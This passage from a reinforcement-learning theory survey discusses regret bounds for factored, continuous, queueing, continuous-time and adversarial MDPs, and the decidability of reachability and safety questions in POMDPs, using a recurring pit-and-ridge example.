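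With the ladder in place, the best policy is to climb the slope at every opportunity, so an agent that has learned this policy spends about 83% of its time in the pit waiting for the ladder to work. If the ladder disappears at a random moment, the agent is probably already in the pit and can't get out. If the agent is outside, it can't discover the change without falling in, and a learner that restarts will climb the slope again to collect new data.

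The safe set is more robust to change because it depends only on which transitions are possible. If a designer calculates it using every transition that might be possible at any time during the run, a filter based on it stays valid however the environment switches among these transitions. However, the safe set is smaller, since the agent has to avoid actions that are dangerous only some of the time.

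### Environments made of many parts

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless when there are billions of states, unless the states have structure the learner can exploit. In a factored MDP, a state consists of d factors, and the next value of each factor depends on only a few factors. Suppose 30 servers are connected in a ring, and each is either working or not. A server's next condition depends only on its current condition, those of its two neighbours and the administrator's action. There are about a billion states, but for each server and action, the learner needs to estimate only what happens under the eight possible combinations of the server's condition and its neighbours' conditions.

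*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gives a regret bound that sums one term per factor. If the learner knows which servers affect which, the bound in this example is of order 120·D·√(AT), while UCRL2's bound has a billion in place of 120.

They also gave the first regret bound for a learner that has to discover the connections. Once a learner knows everything that affects a server, information about other servers shouldn't change its predictions. Their algorithm, SLF-UCRL, discards any proposed set of influences if adding more information does change the predictions. In the worst case, not knowing the connections multiplies the bound by about 11,500 for 30 two-valued factors that each depend on three factors. In a test with four servers, SLF-UCRL did about as well as an algorithm that knew the connections, and much better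 than one that ignored them.

The algorithm needs a planner to solve factored MDPs, which can take exponential time. Rosenberg and Mansour also proved that regret must grow exponentially with the number of factors that influence each factor, so the method works only when this number is small.

The bound also contains D, which can grow with the number of states. If each server independently had a 50% chance of working at each step, the agent would need about a billion steps on average to reach any particular combination of working servers. D would then be about a billion, even though no sensible policy depends on reaching that combination.

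### Continuous states

When states are points in a continuous space, D is usually infinite because the agent may never land on one exact point. The bias span H can still be finite, and a smoothness assumption lets the learner treat nearby states as the same. Ortner and Ryabko took this approach in 2012.

A rough calculation gives the regret from dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces and treating each piece as a single state. Suppose rewards and transition probabilities change by at most about L/n within each piece. Ortner and colleagues showed that changing the rewards by Δ_r and the transition probabilities by Δ_p changes the best average reward by at most Δ_r + H·Δ_p. The approximation therefore loses reward on the order of H·L/n per step, and learning an MDP with n states adds regret of order H·n·√(AT). With n around T^(1/4), both losses grow like T^(3/4) over T steps.

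In d dimensions, the same calculation gives T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), which matches the exponent in Plaut and colleagues' bound for an agent with a mentor. Both methods must cover the space with small regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension.

### A queue where the diameter hardly matters

Some environments have a very large diameter but are easy to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023) studied a processor that handles a queue of jobs. The state is the number of jobs in the queue, and the action is the processor's speed. Higher speeds use more energy, but a job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and incurs a penalty.

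The longer the queue, the more often jobs leave, so a full queue is extremely rare. Suppose there are ten states, new jobs arrive at an empty queue as often as a single waiting job leaves unprocessed, and arrivals slow down as the queue fills. Even with the processor switched off, the queue is full only one billionth of the time, and an empty queue takes more than a billion steps on average to fill. In general, D grows roughly like S^S.

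However, Anselmi and colleagues proved that, for a slightly modified UCRL2, the main term of the regret is of order √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that doesn't depend on S or D. Under every policy, the queue tends to be no longer than with the processor off. The learner therefore rarely visits the long-queue states, and its errors there add very little to the regret. The bias span also points to low regret, because it grows only linearly with S.

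The result has two weaknesses. The algorithm has to be given the set of possible transitions, in which the queue grows or shrinks by at most one job at a time. The bound also has a second term that grows only like T^(1/4) but contains high powers of D. In the example with ten states, this term is above 10⁶⁰, so the theorem explains why UCRL2 eventually does well but gives no useful guarantee for runs of realistic length.

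The result is also less helpful for safety. If a full queue is unsafe, its rarity means it has little effect on regret and is hard to learn about.

### Continuous time

In a continuous-time MDP, the agent stays in each state for a random length of time that depends on the action it chose. Uniformization converts this into an ordinary MDP by adding a clock that ticks at random, at least as often as the fastest transition happens. Suppose that in the pit example a climb takes ten minutes on average and everything else takes one. With one tick a minute on average, a climb succeeds at each tick with probability 0.09, ends in a fall with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. The diameter D is then measured in ticks, so a clock that ticks ten times as often makes D ten times as large without changing the environment.

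Gao and Zhou (2023), in *Logarithmic regret bounds for continuous-time average-reward Markov decision processes*, adapted UCRL2 to continuous time and proved that its regret grows like log T, the slowest possible rate. The algorithm uses a more robust estimate of the mean waiting time than a plain average, which occasional very long waits make too unreliable. The theorem assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state and that the learner knows which transitions are possible. It therefore doesn't cover the pit, with or without a ladder, because an agent that never climbs doesn't keep visiting the ridge.

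### Opponents who choose the rewards

So far, rewards and transitions have been random, but an opponent could choose them to make learning as hard as possible. The usual benchmark is then the stationary policy that would have earned the most over the whole run, given the rewards the opponent chose.

If the opponent can react to the agent, low regret may be impossible even in a small communicating environment. Suppose there are four rooms in a ring, and at each step the agent stays or moves to a neighbouring room. The opponent always places the next reward of 1 in the room opposite the agent, so the agent never gets it. Over T steps, some room has the reward at least T/4 times, and an agent that had stayed there would have collected it each time. Jaksch and colleagues cite a general result that such an opponent can make regret grow linearly.

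Researchers therefore usually assume that the opponent fixes all the rewards before the run starts. *Learning in Online MDPs* (Chandrasekaran and Tewari, 2021) compares how fast regret must grow under this assumption when the learner knows the transition probabilities.

| Environment | Learner sees all rewards after each step | Learner sees only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| no states, only a choice of action | √T | √T |
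| ergodic | √T | √T, with an extra assumption |
| communicating | √T | T^(2/3) |

Chandrasekaran and Tewari proved the √T result for communicating environments. With deterministic transitions, their algorithm adds random noise to each policy's total so far and follows the policy with the best noisy total. The noise makes switches rare. When the algorithm switches, it computes the state the new policy would have reached by now if it had run from the beginning, moves to that state, and follows the new policy from there. Each switch takes a limited number of steps, and there are on the order of √T switches.

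An agent that sees only its own rewards has to travel to other states to find out what other policies would earn, so its regret grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. The T^(2/3) rate is the best possible, even with deterministic transitions.

For random transitions, Chandrasekaran and Tewari's √T algorithm takes exponential time and needs a state where the agent can wait, because otherwise the agent may be unable to match the timing of the policy it wants to follow. In the pit example, an agent that walks back and forth between home and the field is at home on every second step. If the opponent gives reward at home only on the other steps, the agent always misses it and can't shift its timing without a waiting action.

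### Opponents who choose the transitions

An opponent who controls the transitions is much more dangerous than one who controls only the losses, because a single step can have lasting consequences. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) notes that low regret is impossible in general and gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C^P, up to logarithmic factors, where C^P measures how much the opponent interferes with the transitions. Regret is still of order √T if C^P is no larger than √T, but C^P can be as large as T, which makes the bound trivial.

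*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives a regret bound of order τ²·√(T·S·A), up to logarithmic factors. The bound relies on fast mixing, which means that the agent's position soon stops depending on where it was before, and τ measures how long this takes. A trap breaks this condition because an agent inside it stays there forever.

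In a two-player stochastic game, the next state depends on both players' actions. A more realistic goal is then to earn the value of the game, which is the most the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The safe set needs no such adjustment, because its calculation already allows for the worst outcome of every action.

### When the agent can't see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the current state. The agent can keep track of a belief, which is the probability that it is in each state given its past actions and observations. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, questions about reachability are much harder.

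Suppose the field has two slopes. One leads to the ridge and the other to the pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. At each step, it can either climb or take a reading that points to the correct slope 80% of the time. If one slope is k readings ahead of the other, it is the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + 4^k), which is about 0.1% for k = 5. By waiting for a larger lead, the agent can bring its chance of reaching the ridge arbitrarily close to 1. The chance never equals 1, because the agent has to climb to reach the ridge, and whenever it climbs it may be on the wrong slope. By contrast, in an MDP whose states are visible, some policy always attains the best reach probability.

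*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises which questions an algorithm can answer, and adds results for POMDPs in which every visited state has some chance of being revealed to the agent. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the contrasting results for reaching a target and staying safe. A question is "undecidable" if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs.

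| Question | Visible states | Hidden states | Hidden states, sometimes announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the target with probability 1? | polynomial time | exponential time | exponential time |
| Can it get as close to 1 as it likes? | polynomial time | undecidable | exponential time |
| What is the best reach probability, approximately? | polynomial time | undecidable | exponential time |
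| What is the best chance of staying safe forever, approximately? | polynomial time | computable | exponential time |

The third question is undecidable even when only a very rough answer is needed. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can always tell whether the highest probability of reaching the target is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

Staying safe is easier than reaching a target, for much the same reason that the safe-set calculation works. Suppose the agent knows only that it is in one of several states, and no policy is certain to keep it safe whichever state it starts in. Then under every policy, at least one of these states leads to an accident within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability. An algorithm can use this to find lower bounds on the chance of staying safe that eventually meet the upper bounds from longer and longer finite runs. No comparable limit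 exists for reaching a target, where a policy may improve its chances by ever smaller amounts.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that deciding whether some policy stays safe with probability 1 can take exponential time. It then constructs a POMDP whose best long-run average reward is above 1/2 if such a policy exists and below 1/2 otherwise. Approximating the best average reward is therefore at least as hard.

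Occasional announcements make reachability questions decidable. In the example with two slopes, suppose one reading in a hundred reveals the correct slope for certain. The agent can wait for that reading, which takes 100 steps on average, and then reach the ridge with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues proved that if every visited state has some chance of being announced, an agent that can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also reach it with probability 1.

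Fijalkow and colleagues found another class of POMDPs in which an algorithm can approximate the best reach probability to any accuracy. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that knows its state never loses track of it. The two slopes example belongs to this class even without announcements, because the correct slope never changes. The class also includes any problem in which the agent sees its position but doesn't know which of finitely many MDPs it is in, provided it starts with a probability for each. For example, suppose that in the pit example there is a probability of 1/2 that climbs always succeed and a probability of 1/2 that they fail one time in ten. The best chance of reaching the ridge is then 0.95.

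The Minmax penalty doesn't carry over to hidden states. In the example with two slopes, an agent that must eventually climb can always reduce its risk a little by waiting for one more reading in favour of the same slope. The differences in safety between policies become arbitrarily small, so C is effectively 0 and no finite penalty makes the agent as safe as possible. If the penalty is 1 for each reading and 1,100 for climbing the wrong slope, the best policy is to climb once one slope is five readings ahead, with a 0.1% risk of falling. Raising the penalty for the wrong slope to 11,000 increases the required lead to seven readings and reduces the risk to 0.006%.
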